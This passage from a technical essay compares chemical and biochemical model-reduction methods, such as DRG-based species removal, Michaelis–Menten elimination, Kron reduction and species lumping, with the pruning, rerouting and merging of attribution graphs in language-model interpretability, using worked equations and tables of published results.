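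The circuit search ACDC works similarly, but it applies its cut-off to each removal separately, whereas Niemeyer and colleagues limit the total change from all removals. Many small changes can therefore add up to a large one in ACDC.

Their results, all with a 30% limit on the largest error in ignition delay, were:

| Fuel | Species in full mechanism | DRGEP cut-off | Species after DRGEP | Species after sensitivity analysis |
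|---|---|---|---|---|
| n-heptane | 561 | 0.01 | 173 | 108 |
| iso-octane | 857 | 0.004 | 232 | 165 |
| n-decane, wide range | 2,115 | 0.0014 | 381 | 202 |
| n-decane, high temperature | 2,115 | 0.007 | 68 | 51 |

The first three rows cover temperatures of 600 to 1,600 K and pressures of 1 to 20 atmospheres. The last row covers only 1,000 to 1,300 K at one atmosphere, and this narrower range allowed a mechanism a quarter of the size.

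The cut-offs that met the same error limit differ by a factor of seven. A chemist who used the n-heptane cut-off of 0.01 for n-decane would have removed too many species. Interpretability researchers, by contrast, commonly use the same 80% threshold for every prompt without checking how much error it causes.

DRG followed by sensitivity analysis removed fewer species, leaving 153 for n-heptane and 211 for iso-octane. Niemeyer and colleagues attribute this to "shielding". Because DRG does not account for distance from the targets, it gives some remote species high scores, and the routine then keeps them without testing. For n-heptane, DRG protected 129 species in this way, and the combined method removed 46 of them.

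Smaller mechanisms are possible. In *Strategies for mechanism reduction for large hydrocarbons*, Lu and Law cut an n-heptane mechanism to 78 species, with an error that Niemeyer and colleagues put at about 30%. They applied DRG twice before the sensitivity analysis, recalculating the scores for the smaller network the second time. A 30% limit is also loose compared with the errors of about 1% in Liu and colleagues' larger gasoline mechanism. For iso-octane, Pepiot and Pitsch needed 234 species to keep the largest error below 5% and 196 for an error of about 16%. With fewer than 129 species, the fuel failed to ignite under some of the conditions.

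### Why the cut-off is a poor guide to the error

Nagy and Turányi argue in *Mechanism Reduction Based on Simulation Error Minimization* that the cut-off "cannot be related directly to the error of reduction". They lowered the DRG cut-off step by step on a 345-species model of methane in a fuel cell. The number of retained species rose steadily, but the error fell in large jumps and sometimes rose again. Mechanisms of very different sizes had almost the same error.

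Other results fit this pattern. For n-decane over the wide range, sensitivity analysis removed 179 more species, but the largest error fell from 27% to 25%. In *Automated Simulation Error based Reduction of Large Chemical Mechanisms*, Raghavee, Ramanathan and Kaisare used a similar loop with a 1% limit on a small hydrogen model. DRG cut the model from nine species to six with an error of 0.61%, and removing eight more reactions lowered the error to 0.35%. Since errors can cancel, a smaller error doesn't necessarily mean that the remaining network is closer to the original, and checking only one quantity cannot show whether it is.

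Nagy and Turányi's own method relies more heavily on simulation. It starts from the important species, tries adding many different groups of strongly connected species, runs each candidate network, and builds on the best ones. With a 5% limit on the fuel-cell model, the methods compared as follows:

| Method | Species kept | Time to find them |
|---|---|---|
| DRGEP | 80 | 1 minute |
| DRG with sensitivity analysis | 57 | 10 minutes |
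| Nagy and Turányi, few candidates | 60 | 12 minutes |
| Nagy and Turányi, many candidates | 47 | 10.5 hours |

This is a single test, run at one temperature and pressure by the inventors of the winning method. It still suggests that chemists can find smaller networks by using more simulation, but that the computation needed rises steeply.

Testing species one at a time can also misjudge groups, a problem Turányi pointed out in earlier work. As with backups in circuits, removing a whole group may cause a large error even if removing any one of its species is harmless. The loop would detect that error and stop, so the result would stay within the limit, but it might stop too early and keep species it could have removed. Niemeyer and colleagues suggested combining sensitivity analysis with Pepiot and Pitsch's group scores but did not test the idea.

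### Graph searches and fast reversible reactions

The same formula and cut-off can give different networks if the software searches the graph differently. Niemeyer and Sung (2016), in *On the importance of graph search algorithms for DRGEP-based mechanism reduction methods*, shuffled the list of species in the n-heptane model and ran DRGEP with several search algorithms. Depth-first search, which follows one path as far as it can before turning back, gave results that depended on the order of the list. Basic breadth-first search, which explores all of a species' neighbours before moving on, did too. Neither reliably finds the strongest path, so both can score a species too low and delete it by mistake. Dijkstra's algorithm, the standard method for finding shortest routes, gave the same result for every order.

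This affects the 2010 results, which used a form of depth-first search. For n-heptane, with the same error limit and range of conditions, Dijkstra's algorithm and the scaling for inactive targets reduced the DRGEP mechanism from 173 species to 131. Better search and scaling therefore achieved some of the improvement that had seemed to require sensitivity analysis, but not all of it, since sensitivity analysis had reached 108 species. Influence scores avoid the problem because the matrix formula adds up every path exactly.

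Fast reversible reactions cause a numerical problem. In a constructed example, Y turns into X at a rate of 1,000,000, X turns back into Y at 999,999, and X also turns into Z at a rate of 1. The net flow from Y to X is 1, so X's link to Z has a DRG strength of one half. But an error of one part in a million in either large rate could double the net flow or reduce it to zero. If the software treats the two directions as separate reactions, the link to Z has a strength of one in two million, and any ordinary cut-off would remove it.

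In *On the applicability of directed relation graphs* (2006), Lu and Law examined how reactions with large forward and backward rates can make slower reactions look negligible. They require such reactions to be entered as reversible, with the backward rate calculated from the equilibrium constant, and they give a minimum accuracy for the sampled data. *RePlaChem* may have this problem because the plasma software it works with lists forward and backward reactions separately, so both large rates would enter the production and consumption totals. Nikolaou and colleagues nevertheless report relatively small losses of accuracy on a methane–hydrogen plasma with 77 species.

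Chemists can subtract the two large rates because they know both belong to the same reaction. An attribution graph can also contain two large contributions that nearly cancel, but it doesn't mark the features behind them as a pair.

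## Removing a node while keeping its effect

The scores that chemists and interpretability researchers use all rank nodes for deletion, and deleting a node also removes its effect. *DifFRACT*, which builds attribution graphs for image generators, measures this loss. The contributions in a full graph add up to a known total. Pruning at the default settings divides the number of nodes by about 2.4 and the number of edges by about ten, and it raises the average relative error in that total by about 4 percentage points.

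Elimination removes a node and transfers its effect to the remaining nodes. Biochemists have done this with enzymes for about a century, and their experience shows when it works and how it fails.

### The quasi-steady-state approximation

An enzyme E binds a substrate S to form an intermediate C, which either falls apart again or releases a product P:

E + S ⇌ C → E + P

Let k_f be the rate constant for binding, k_b for falling apart and k_cat for releasing the product. Using the same letters for concentrations,

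dC/dt = k_f E S − (k_b + k_cat) C

The total amount of enzyme, E_T = E + C, stays constant, so E_T − C can replace E. The quasi-steady-state approximation assumes that C settles quickly and sets dC/dt to zero. Solving for C gives

C = E_T S / (K_M + S), where K_M = (k_b + k_cat) / k_f

Product forms at the rate k_cat C. Substituting for C gives

dP/dt = k_cat E_T S / (K_M + S)

This is the Michaelis–Menten rate law, where K_M is the Michaelis constant. Dropping the intermediate, C, would have stopped the reaction. The rate law removes C but keeps its effect, so when there is plenty of substrate, nearly all the enzyme is occupied and the rate levels off at k_cat E_T.

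To use the law, modellers usually also replace S with S_T − P, where S_T is the initial amount of substrate. This ignores the substrate held in the intermediate. Segel and Slemrod showed that the approximation is valid when

E_T / (K_M + S_T) ≪ 1

The ratio is the share of the substrate that would be in the intermediate at the start, according to the formula for C.

Kim and Tyson (2020), in *Misuse of the Michaelis–Menten rate law for protein interaction networks*, simulated one case that meets the condition and one that doesn't, both with K_M = 1 and S_T = 9. When E_T = 1, the ratio E_T/(K_M + S_T) is 0.1, and the reduced model predicts the product accurately. When E_T = 10, the ratio is 1, and the prediction is far off.

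In the second case, the reduced model starts about a third too fast because it counts the substrate twice. The formula gives C = 10 × 9 / (1 + 9) = 9, which puts all the substrate in the intermediate, while the rate law still treats all of it as free. Counting each unit only once gives C = 6.8. In the first case, the two values are 0.90 and 0.89.

### How small the ratio has to be

The condition "much less than 1" does not specify the size of the error. Eilertsen, Schnell and Walcher (2023), in *Rigorous estimates for the quasi-steady state approximation of the Michaelis-Menten reaction mechanism*, point out that the usual arguments compare rough timescales and so cannot give a reliable figure. They prove that if a modeller applies the rate law from the start of the reaction, the error in free substrate relative to the initial amount is at most of the order of the Segel–Slemrod ratio.

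The proof assumes that the ratio is small because there is little enzyme, while the other quantities stay within fixed limits. Adding more and more substrate also brings the ratio toward zero, but the approximation is wrong in that limit, so we also need to know why the ratio is small.

Simulations by Eilertsen and colleagues suggest a tighter limit, which they could not prove:

E_T / (K_M + S_T) × (K_S + S_T) / (K_M + S_T), where K_S = k_b / k_f

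In Kim and Tyson's accurate case, K_S is 0.9, so the limit is 0.1 × 9.9 / 10, or about 10% of the initial substrate. The error is in the free substrate, because the intermediate takes up about 0.9 of the 9 units. The product curve is still accurate, so whether the reduction is good enough depends on whether a modeller wants to predict the free substrate or the product.

Similarly, a reduced model can reach the right final state with the wrong timing. In *Regulation of cytoplasmic polyadenylation can generate a bistable switch*, the reduced models of a molecular switch reached the right steady states too quickly under one set of conditions. Under another set, they got both the timing and the steady states wrong.

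### Reduced models that invent or lose behaviour

The errors can be qualitative. In one of Kim and Tyson's examples, an enzyme called a kinase activates a protein by attaching a phosphate, and another enzyme, a phosphatase, deactivates it by removing the phosphate. The active protein increases production of the kinase, which creates a positive feedback loop. When there is as much phosphatase as protein, the reduced model has two stable states for any basal rate of kinase production between 0.19 and 0.82. The full model has only one stable state at every rate, so the second stable state is an artefact of the approximation.

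The validity condition often fails in cell signalling. In metabolism, substrates are typically about a thousand times more concentrated than enzymes, but in signalling, enzymes and their substrates are both proteins and have roughly comparable concentrations.

Early models of the cell cycle by Tyson, Novak and colleagues used the rate law in this way. Later work found that some of them could not have two stable states once all the reactions were written out. Experiments had confirmed that the cell cycle switches between stable states, as the models predicted, so comparing the models with experiments would not have revealed that the method behind the prediction was unreliable.

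Reduction can also cause the opposite error, losing a behavior that the full model has. Kim and Tyson describe a feedback loop in which a repressor binds the activator of the repressor's own gene. The full model can oscillate when the repressor and activator are present in similar amounts, but the reduced model never does.

They recommend tracking S + C instead of S. The sum changes more slowly than S, so C has more time to settle, and no substrate is counted twice. The corresponding validity measure is at most k_cat / (4(k_b + k_cat)), which is always below 0.25 and is 0.025 in both cases above. Ciliberto, Capuani and Tyson (2007), in *Modeling Networks of Coupled Enzymatic Reactions Using the Total Quasi-Steady State Approximation*, extended the method to networks. However, according to *Universally valid reduction of multiscale stochastic biochemical systems using simple non-elementary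 propensities*, the version for randomly fluctuating molecule numbers can distort oscillations when two tightly binding molecules are present in nearly equal numbers.

Checking each reaction separately does not solve the problem either. *The Limitations of Model-Based Experimental Design and Parameter Estimation in Sloppy Systems* notes that the Segel–Slemrod condition applies to one isolated reaction and is generally not sufficient within a network. Radulescu and colleagues also found no simple rule for identifying which species to eliminate, unless there is a hint such as a small, fixed total amount of enzyme.

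### Kron reduction

Electrical engineers use similar algebra to remove junctions from circuits of resistors, a technique called Kron reduction. They set the current into a junction equal to the current out, solve for the junction's voltage and substitute the result into the other equations. In *A Graph-Theoretical Approach for the Analysis and Model Reduction*, Rao, van der Schaft and Jayawardhana (2012) applied this method to chemical reaction networks, using a graph with a node for each complex, meaning a combination of chemical species.

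A matrix L describes the graph. Each diagonal entry is the total of the rate constants for reactions leaving a node. Each off-diagonal entry is minus the rate constant for the reaction from one node to another. If 1 labels the nodes to keep and 2 the nodes to remove, the reduced matrix is

L̂ = L₁₁ − L₁₂ L₂₂⁻¹ L₂₁

The last term accounts for everything that passes through the removed nodes. In the earlier A → B → C network, removing B changes the entry from A to C from 0 to

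0 − (−k₂)(1/k₂)(−k₁) = −k₁

A now turns directly into C with rate constant k₁, as it did when db/dt was set to zero. *Model-order reduction of biochemical reaction networks* (Rao, van der Schaft and colleagues, 2012) proves that the reduced matrix always describes another reaction network, so a biochemist can still read it as a set of reactions.

With enzyme rate laws, the entries of L depend on concentrations, including those of the species being removed. *A model reduction method for biochemical reaction networks* holds the removed species' concentrations fixed, which keeps the formulas simple but adds another approximation. The method tests removing each complex in turn by simulating the reduced model and measuring how far a chosen set of species deviates from the full model. It then removes the complex whose removal gave the smallest average relative deviation, and repeats until the deviation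 would exceed a limit, here 10%.

The method reduced a model of sugar breakdown in yeast from 12 variables to 7 and from 88 parameters to 50, with an average deviation of 8%. It reduced a model of fat breakdown in rat liver from 42 variables to 29, with an average deviation of 7.5%, after some simplification by hand. These deviations are averaged over several species and a period of time, so the error for one species at one moment could be much larger. The method did not eliminate the fastest-settling species first, even though fast settling is the usual reason for eliminating a species.

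### Error bounds for eliminated species

Simulations measure the error only for the starting conditions tested. *Guaranteed error bounds for structured complexity reduction of biochemical networks* (Prescott and Papachristodoulou, 2012) calculates an upper bound on the worst-case error as a function of the starting concentrations. The method combines the full and reduced models into one system whose output is the difference between them, then uses sum-of-squares decomposition to bound that output.

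For example, the polynomial x² − 2x + 2 equals (x − 1)² + 1. A square is never negative, so we know without testing individual values that the polynomial is at least 1 for every x. A computer can search for similar rewritings of much larger polynomials, but Rao and colleagues warn that applying such methods to Michaelis–Menten and other general rate laws is a significant computational problem.

A bound may also be misleading if the rate constants are uncertain. In A → B → C, with k₁ = 1 and k₂ = 100, B never holds more than 1% of the material. If k₂ is really 10, B reaches nearly 8%, and eliminating it causes a correspondingly larger error. In *Robustness guarantees for structured model reduction of dynamical systems*, Pandey and Murray (2022) calculate how sensitive the reduction error is to such uncertainty, using a direct method for linear models and one based on sensitivity analysis that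 also works for nonlinear models. They choose between reduced models automatically, based on both the size of the error and its robustness. They apply this to models of gene expression and of a circuit that controls the size of a bacterial population.

### Rerouting in an attribution graph

No published work appears to have used elimination to simplify attribution graphs, but the derivation is short. Let x be the list of node values and W(t,s) the linear weight from source s to target t. Let b contain the constants, such as biases and the values of tokens and error nodes, which have no inputs. While every feature in the graph stays on, its activation equals its total input. If K is the set of nodes to keep and R the set to remove,

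x_K = W_KK x_K + W_KR x_R + b_K

x_R = W_RK x_K + W_RR x_R + b_R

Solving the second equation gives

x_R = (I − W_RR)⁻¹ (W_RK x_K + b_R)

Substituting this into the first gives a smaller graph with these weights and constants:

new weights = W_KK + W_KR (I − W_RR)⁻¹ W_RK

new constants = b_K + W_KR (I − W_RR)⁻¹ b_R

This is Kron reduction applied to the matrix I − W. The inverse of I − W_RR always exists because an attribution graph has no loops. It equals I + W_RR + W_RR² + …, a sum that ends after the longest path through the removed nodes. For example, suppose a token feeds into feature F with weight 2. F feeds into the output directly, with weight 1, and through a second feature, with weights 3 and 0.5. Removing both features leaves one edge from the token to the output, with weight 2 × 1 + 2 × 3 × 0.5 = 5.

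Every remaining node keeps exactly the same value. Interventions on the remaining nodes also have the same effects as in the full graph, as long as no feature switches on or off. *Theoretical Aspects of Cyclic Structural Causal Models* (Bongers, Peters and colleagues, 2016) proves a general version of this for causal models, including those with loops, under a condition on the removed variables.

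*SCAN* (2026) already computes a similar sum over all paths in an attribution graph, but uses it to decide which edges and nodes to delete. In the earlier constructed example, dropping features C and D left a total of 0 instead of 8. Eliminating them would add a direct edge of +8 from the input to the output and restore the correct total.

The result is exact only for the patched copy of the model, so it still omits any influence on the attention patterns.

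### When a removed feature switches off

Thresholds limit how far a rerouted graph applies beyond its own prompt. In a constructed example, a feature K depends on an input e, and the output depends on both:

K = max(0, 2e − 1)

output = e + 3K

Deleting K leaves output = e. Eliminating it while it is on gives output = e + 3(2e − 1) = 7e − 3.

| Input e | Full graph | K deleted | K eliminated |
|---|---|---|---|
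| 1 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | −1.25 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | −3 |

Eliminating K is exact only when e is at least 0.5. Below that, K is off in the full graph, so deleting it is exact. Elimination is inexact there because the rerouted edge still carries an effect, as if K had a negative value, which K can never have.

The last row matters because researchers often test a graph by setting a node to zero. Starting from e = 1, the rerouted graph predicts that this will lower the output by 7, but the output falls by 4. The graph therefore fails this test even though it matches perfectly on its own prompt.

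For units without a positive threshold, Sharifi-Zarchi and Bahmani (2026), in *Generalization, Explainability and Limitation of Weight-Space Programming*, give the exact cost of wrongly assuming that a unit is on:

change in output = −o × max(0, −z)

Here z is the unit's input and o is its weight to the output. At e = 0.25, z is −0.5 and o is 3, so the change is −1.5, which matches the table. When Sharifi-Zarchi and Bahmani tested how well GPT-6-Astra, an OpenAI model, could edit the weights of small neural networks, its failures included this mistake of treating a nonlinear network as if it were linear.

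When a transcoder feature has a positive threshold, the error appears suddenly as the input falls below it. For example, if a feature passes on its input only above 0.5, an input of 0.49 gives an activation of 0, but the rerouted graph still passes on 0.49.

When many features are removed, the rerouted graph is valid only where all of them stay on. The formula for x_R gives their activations in terms of the kept nodes, so a researcher can check each one against its threshold. A feature barely above its threshold is a poor candidate for removal, however small its influence score, because a small change could turn it off and make the graph invalid. Features that were off must also stay off, which is harder to check because the graph has no nodes for them.

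Methods for compressing neural networks make such checks across a whole set of inputs. *Lossless Compression of Deep Neural Networks* (2020) removes units that are off for every input in a stated domain and merges some of those that are always on. *Scaling Up Exact Neural Network Compression by ReLU Stability* (2021) also shows that if every unit in a layer is always on, the layer can be folded into the next without changing the output.

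Transcoder features are poor candidates for this treatment because training pushes them to be off most of the time. Few are likely to stay on across a varied set of prompts, so eliminating one will usually be safe only for a single prompt and small changes to it. Dropping a feature that is off throughout the chosen domain, however, does not change the computation there.

The quasi-steady-state approximation in enzyme models is slightly wrong almost everywhere, and its error grows as the ratio rises. But a rerouted attribution graph has no error inside its domain, so a perfect match on the original prompt doesn't show how close the domain's boundary is.

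### Extra edges and hidden steps

Elimination can make a graph harder to read even though it removes nodes. *Kron Reduction of Graphs with Applications to Electrical Networks* (2011) shows that removing a node connects all of its neighbours to each other. In an attribution graph, each of the node's sources gains an edge to each of its targets. Removing a feature with 10 incoming and 10 outgoing edges therefore deletes 20 edges and can add as many as 100. The same problem arises in chemistry, where *A model reduction method for biochemical reaction networks* gives an example in which removing a complex with three neighbours leaves as many reactions and parameters as before.

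A researcher could then drop the weakest new edges, but that would bring back the dropping error. A better approach is to remove only features with a single source or a single target, since this never increases the number of edges. The chain of Copenhagen features in the earlier per-layer graph might be a good candidate, but some of those features also activate a Denmark feature.

Rerouted edges also mix direct and indirect effects. In the example with K, the edge from e to the output has weight 7, of which only 1 is direct. A reader could mistake the edge for a single step, and could no longer work out from the graph what would happen if K were ablated.

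Keeping the threshold inside the new rule avoids the switching error. The rule output = e + 3 max(0, 2e − 1) is correct for every e. Similarly, the Michaelis–Menten formula in enzyme kinetics includes the levelling-off of the rate. But a rule that contains K's whole calculation removes K from the diagram without making the computation simpler.

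## When species can be merged, and how large the error can be

Chemists call the merging of species "lumping". Petroleum chemists, for example, sort compounds into four classes: paraffins, olefins, naphthenes and aromatics. In 1969 Wei and Kuo asked when such a class behaves as a unit in a reaction. *Lumping of reaction networks* (Eilertsen, Romanovski and colleagues, 2026) reports that Wei and Kuo found the exact condition for networks in which every reaction turns one species into one other, and that Li and Rabitz later extended it to nonlinear networks.

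### When the merged system can run by itself

Write the full network as dx/dt = f(x), where x lists the concentrations. A matrix L with fewer rows than columns turns x into a shorter list, y = Lx, and each row of L holds the weights of one merged variable. The merger is exact if Lf(x) depends on x only through Lx, which means that some function g satisfies

L f(x) = g(Lx), for every x

The left side is the rate at which the merged variables change, so

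dy/dt = L f(x) = g(Lx) = g(y)

Only y appears in the last expression, so the initial merged values determine the merged values at every later time, regardless of how each one divides among its members. This condition resembles the one for causal abstraction.

Leguizamon-Robayo, Jiménez-Pastor and colleagues (2024), in *Approximate Constrained Lumping of Chemical Reaction Networks*, illustrate this with three invented equations:

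dx₁/dt = (x₂² + 4x₂x₃ + 4x₃²) / (x₁² + 1)

dx₂/dt = (2x₁ − 4x₃) / (x₂ + 2x₃ + 1)

dx₃/dt = (−x₁ − x₂) / (x₂ + 2x₃ + 1)

Let y₁ = x₁ and y₂ = x₂ + 2x₃. The first numerator is (x₂ + 2x₃)², or y₂². Adding twice the third equation to the second cancels x₁ and leaves −2x₂ − 4x₃ in the numerator, which is −2y₂. The three equations become two:

dy₁/dt = y₂² / (y₁² + 1)

dy₂/dt = −2y₂ / (y₂ + 1)

These are exact, but they no longer determine x₂ and x₃ separately. If y₂ is 3, x₂ and x₃ could both be 1, or x₂ could be 3 and x₃ could be 0.

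### Finding a merger that keeps the target quantity

Most of the useful combinations are harder to spot. The general test uses the Jacobian J(x), the table of how each rate responds to a small change in each concentration. A merger is exact if and only if, for every x, each row of L J(x) is a weighted sum of the rows of L. So changing the concentrations without changing the merged variables must also leave the rates of those variables unchanged.

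At x = (1, 0, 0), the example's Jacobian has the rows (0, 0, 0), (2, −2, −8) and (−1, 0, 2). The row of L for x₂ + 2x₃ is (0, 1, 2). Multiplying it by this Jacobian gives (0, −2, −4), which is −2 times the original row, so x₂ + 2x₃ passes at this point.

The Jacobian changes with x, but nobody has to test every point. In the example, every possible Jacobian is a weighted sum of just five of them, so five tests are enough. An algorithm called CLUE uses this fact to build L:

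1. Start with one row for each target quantity.
2. Multiply every row by every sampled Jacobian.
3. If a result is not a weighted sum of the existing rows, add it as a new row.
4. Repeat until no new rows appear.

If the target is x₁, the first row is (1, 0, 0). Multiplying it by the Jacobian at (0, 1, 0) gives (0, 2, 4), which is linearly independent of the first row and corresponds to 2(x₂ + 2x₃). Further multiplications give no more independent rows, so the algorithm stops at two.

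This is constrained lumping, which requires that the merged variables still determine the targets. A merger that works for one target may therefore be useless for another. The merger above also preserves 2x₁ + x₂ + 2x₃, which equals 2y₁ + y₂, but it does not preserve x₁ + x₂ + x₃. Starting the algorithm from that sum produces three independent rows, so no exact linear merger can shrink the system and keep that target.

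### Mergers that depend on equal rates

The simplest mergers put each species in exactly one group and add up the members of each group. Eilertsen and colleagues prove in general that such a merger passes the Jacobian test exactly when all members of each group have the same total effect on every group, including their own. For example, if X₁ and X₃ each convert reversibly to X₂, with rate constants k and k′ for the conversion into X₂, merging X₁ and X₃ is exact only when k = k′. Otherwise, the rate at which the group shrinks depends on how much of it is X₁.

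Merging removes more species when a protein has many similar sites. A protein with ten sites that can each carry a phosphate has 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possible forms. If all the sites have the same rate constants, only the number of phosphates matters, so the forms can be merged into 11 groups, one for each count from 0 to 10. This example comes from *Exact maximal reduction of stochastic reaction networks by species lumping* (Cardelli, Perez-Verona and colleagues, 2021), which deals with networks that have so few molecules that chance affects the outcome. Models of these networks predict probabilities, so a merger is exact only if each group's total has the same probabilities as in the full model.

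Species can be merged into a group if replacing one member with another in a reaction doesn't change the total rate of reaching each kind of outcome. Two outcomes are of the same kind if they have the same group totals. The algorithm starts with a coarse grouping and splits any group that fails this condition, which leaves the coarsest grouping that works. The result holds for any starting mixture. The algorithm reduced a model of calcium signalling in nerve cells from 155 species to 75, and a model of a checkpoint in yeast cell division from 24 to 16.

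Species that can be merged exactly can have different functions. In the yeast model, for example, the groups combine a switch protein's two forms, which have contrasting functions.

The condition can also be too strict. In an epidemic model, people at mirror-image positions in a network of contacts may be interchangeable, so only the number infected matters. Cardelli and colleagues show that their method can miss this, because it requires a merger to hold for every combination of counts with the same totals, including some that could never occur, such as a count of two for a single person.

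Eilertsen and colleagues cite a survey in which more than 64% of the models in a public database of biological models allowed an exact merger. But they prove that if every reaction's rate constant can vary independently, the only linear mergers that remain exact are "obvious" ones, which leave out species that the remaining rates do not depend on or use quantities that the reactions conserve. The earlier merger of B and C in A → B → C is an example, since B + C equals the fixed total minus A.

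Less obvious mergers require a special relation between the constants, such as k = k′ in the chain. The protein with ten sites satisfies such a relation because all its sites share the same constants. In a reversible version of the earlier enzyme reaction, a modeller who tracks the conserved totals can merge substrate and product if the enzyme binds both with the same rate constant, but the merged model does not give the amount of product formed.

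Unequal weights allow more mergers, but the right weights may depend on the constants. In A → B → C with k₁ = 1 and k₂ = 100, the combination b − a/99 follows an equation of its own:

d(b − a/99)/dt = −100 (b − a/99)

The combination shrinks almost to zero within a few hundredths of a second, after which b is very nearly a/99, whereas the quasi-steady-state approximation gave a/100. If k₂ were 101, merging with the weight 1/99 would no longer be exact.

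### Measuring the deviation

Measured rate constants will rarely satisfy these relations exactly. Leguizamon-Robayo and colleagues show what happens when the relations nearly hold by changing one coefficient in their example, replacing 4x₂x₃ with 4.05x₂x₃. The first numerator is now y₂² + 0.05x₂x₃, and the extra term depends on how y₂ divides between x₂ and x₃.

To run the merged system anyway, they need a rule for dividing it. They use a matrix L̄, the pseudoinverse of L, which turns the merged values back into a full list of concentrations. Here it sets x₂ to 0.2y₂ and x₃ to 0.4y₂. The deviation at x is the size of the resulting error in the merged rates:

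deviation(x) = ‖L f(L̄Lx) − L f(x)‖

The bars stand for the length of a list of numbers, which is the square root of the sum of their squares. At x = (1, 1, 1), y₂ is 3, so the rule replaces x₂ = 1 and x₃ = 1 with 0.6 and 1.2. The first rate changes from 4.525 to 4.518 and the merged second rate stays the same, so the deviation is 0.007. An exact merger has a deviation of zero everywhere.

With the same rule, the merged equation for y₁ becomes

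dy₁/dt = 1.004y₂² / (y₁² + 1)

while the equation for y₂ does not change. For a run that starts at (1, 1, 1), the deviation stays below 0.05 up to time 1.75.

### The error bound

The deviation is an error in a rate, and such errors can build up. Leguizamon-Robayo and colleagues prove that at every time t up to T,

‖y(t) − Lx(t)‖ ≤ η (e^(aT) − 1) / a

The symbols have these meanings:

- y(t) is the merged model's prediction, and Lx(t) is the correct value from the full model.
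- η is a limit that the deviation never exceeds during the runs in question.
- T is the length of the runs, and e is the constant 2.718….
- a is C‖L‖‖L̄‖. C limits how sharply the rates can vary, so that two states a distance d apart have rates that differ by at most Cd. ‖L‖ and ‖L̄‖ are the most that each matrix can stretch a vector.

The theorem as stated takes C over the starting conditions, but the proof requires C to hold over a region that contains every run from start to finish.

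The proof adds up two sources of error. The deviation adds new error at a rate of at most η. The existing error also makes the merged model calculate its rates from the wrong state, which can increase the error at a rate of at most *a* times its current size. Because this second limit grows with the error, the bound on the total error compounds over time.

For a = 1, the factor multiplying η is 1.72 at T = 1 and about 22,000 at T = 10. With a deviation of 0.05, the error bound would therefore be about 0.09 at T = 1 and about 1,100 at T = 10. Fast reactions make the factor much larger. In the A → B → C network, one rate constant is 100 per second, so a is at least 100 and the factor exceeds 10⁴¹ after one second.

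The bound is so loose because it is calculated as if errors always grew as fast as C permits, but in many networks they shrink. In one constructed example, a merged variable decays at a rate equal to its own size, and the deviation always adds η in the same direction. The error ε then follows dε/dt = −ε + η, so it never exceeds η, although the theorem's bound is at least 22,000η by T = 10. Eilertsen and colleagues report that in simulations of many systems the error stays proportional to the distance from an exact merger at all times, but nobody has proved when this holds.

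### Choosing how much to merge

Leguizamon-Robayo and colleagues call their bound conservative and do not use it to decide how much to merge. Instead, they add a tolerance to CLUE, so that a new row enters L only if the part that the existing rows cannot reproduce is longer than the tolerance. In the 4.05 example, the first Jacobian that matters gives the row (0, 2, 4.05), and the next gives (0, 4.05, 8), which has slightly different proportions. With no tolerance, the algorithm would add the second row too and end with all three variables. With a tolerance of 0.2, it leaves out the second row because the part that the existing rows cannot reproduce is only 0.089 long.

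The merged variable is proportional to x₂ + 2.025x₃. If the two Jacobians had come in the opposite order, the variable would have been proportional to about x₂ + 1.975x₃, so an approximate merger depends partly on which points the algorithm samples first.

They prove that the deviation is at most proportional to the tolerance, but the constants are also too loose to be useful, so they choose a maximum model size and search for the smallest tolerance that meets it. For a 17-variable model of cell death, they asked for at most 11 variables and got 7, the nearest size available. The choice of tolerance is therefore a heuristic, much like the pruning thresholds for attribution graphs. The theorem shows that the error shrinks with the deviation, but it doesn't provide a way to choose the tolerance.

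They tested the method on eight published models, each with one target quantity. This table gives one approximate merger for each, with errors as a percentage of the target's final value:

| Model | Variables | After exact merging | After approximate merging | Error at the end | Largest error during the run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cell death, first version | 13 | 13 | 11 | 1,160% | 1,160% |
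| Cell death, second version | 17 | 17 | 14 | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| Growth factor activation | 13 | 13 | 6 | 0.7% | 4.6% |
| Carbon metabolism in *E. coli* | 87 | 30 | 10 | 31% | 31% |
| Cell-surface receptor | 24 | 19 | 14 | 0.008% | 49% |
| Daily clock of a fungus | 39 | 21 | 5 | 0.02% | 0.05% |
| Insulin signalling | 27 | 23 | 19 | below 0.001% | 0.03% |
| Alzheimer's disease | 68 | 64 | 59 | 2.9% | 7.8% |

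The fungal clock is the clearest success, reduced from 39 variables to 5 with almost no error. Merging failed on the first cell-death model, where the lowest final error at any size was 126%. Leguizamon-Robayo and colleagues describe the errors for both cell-death models as acceptable at around 80% of the original size, but their own figures for the first model show an error of more than eleven times the correct value.

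In the receptor model, the size of the error depends on when it is measured. The target is the total amount of receptor with a phosphate at a particular site, which is the sum of 10 of the 24 variables. Exact merging leaves 19 variables and reproduces the whole curve. The version with 14 variables reaches the right steady state, about 100, but is off by as much as 49 on the way there. It would be adequate for finding the final amount but badly wrong for studying how quickly the receptor responds. The version with 8 variables loses the behaviour altogether, and its final error is 100%.

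Removing a single variable can also make the error jump. In the fungal clock, going from 5 variables to 4 raises the final error from 0.02% to 33%. A smaller model is sometimes more accurate. In the second cell-death model, the final error is 93% with 12 variables but 18% with 2. Leguizamon-Robayo and colleagues attribute such cases to the choice of sampled Jacobians.

A further test started from a protein model with exact symmetries and changed each reaction's rate constant at random by up to 5%, which ruled out exact merging. For the largest version, with 1,032 variables, a smaller model with 4 merged variables predicted the final amount of free enzyme to within 0.6%. Simulating the smaller model took 0.025 seconds instead of 13.3, although finding it took more than six hours. The largest error during the run was again much greater than the final error (0.199 compared with 0.001).

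A modeller could instead set an error limit and simulate each candidate, as Niemeyer and colleagues do when they drop species. The error can rise and then fall as the model shrinks, so the modeller would have to try several sizes instead of stopping at the first failure. They would also have to check the error throughout the run, because the 14-variable receptor model would have passed a limit on the final value alone.

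## Merging features into supernodes

Even a pruned attribution graph has hundreds of nodes, and many of them do nearly the same job. When a model completes the acronym of the made-up National Digital Analytics Group, three features are active on the word "Digital". They respond to different capitalisations and contexts, but for this prompt only the word's first letter matters, and all three have positive edges to the same later nodes. Ameisen and colleagues therefore draw them as one box, called a supernode. Interpretability researchers mostly start from what the features seem to mean when deciding which to merge, whereas chemists merging chemical species can start from a condition on the equations.

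### Why graphs contain so many similar features

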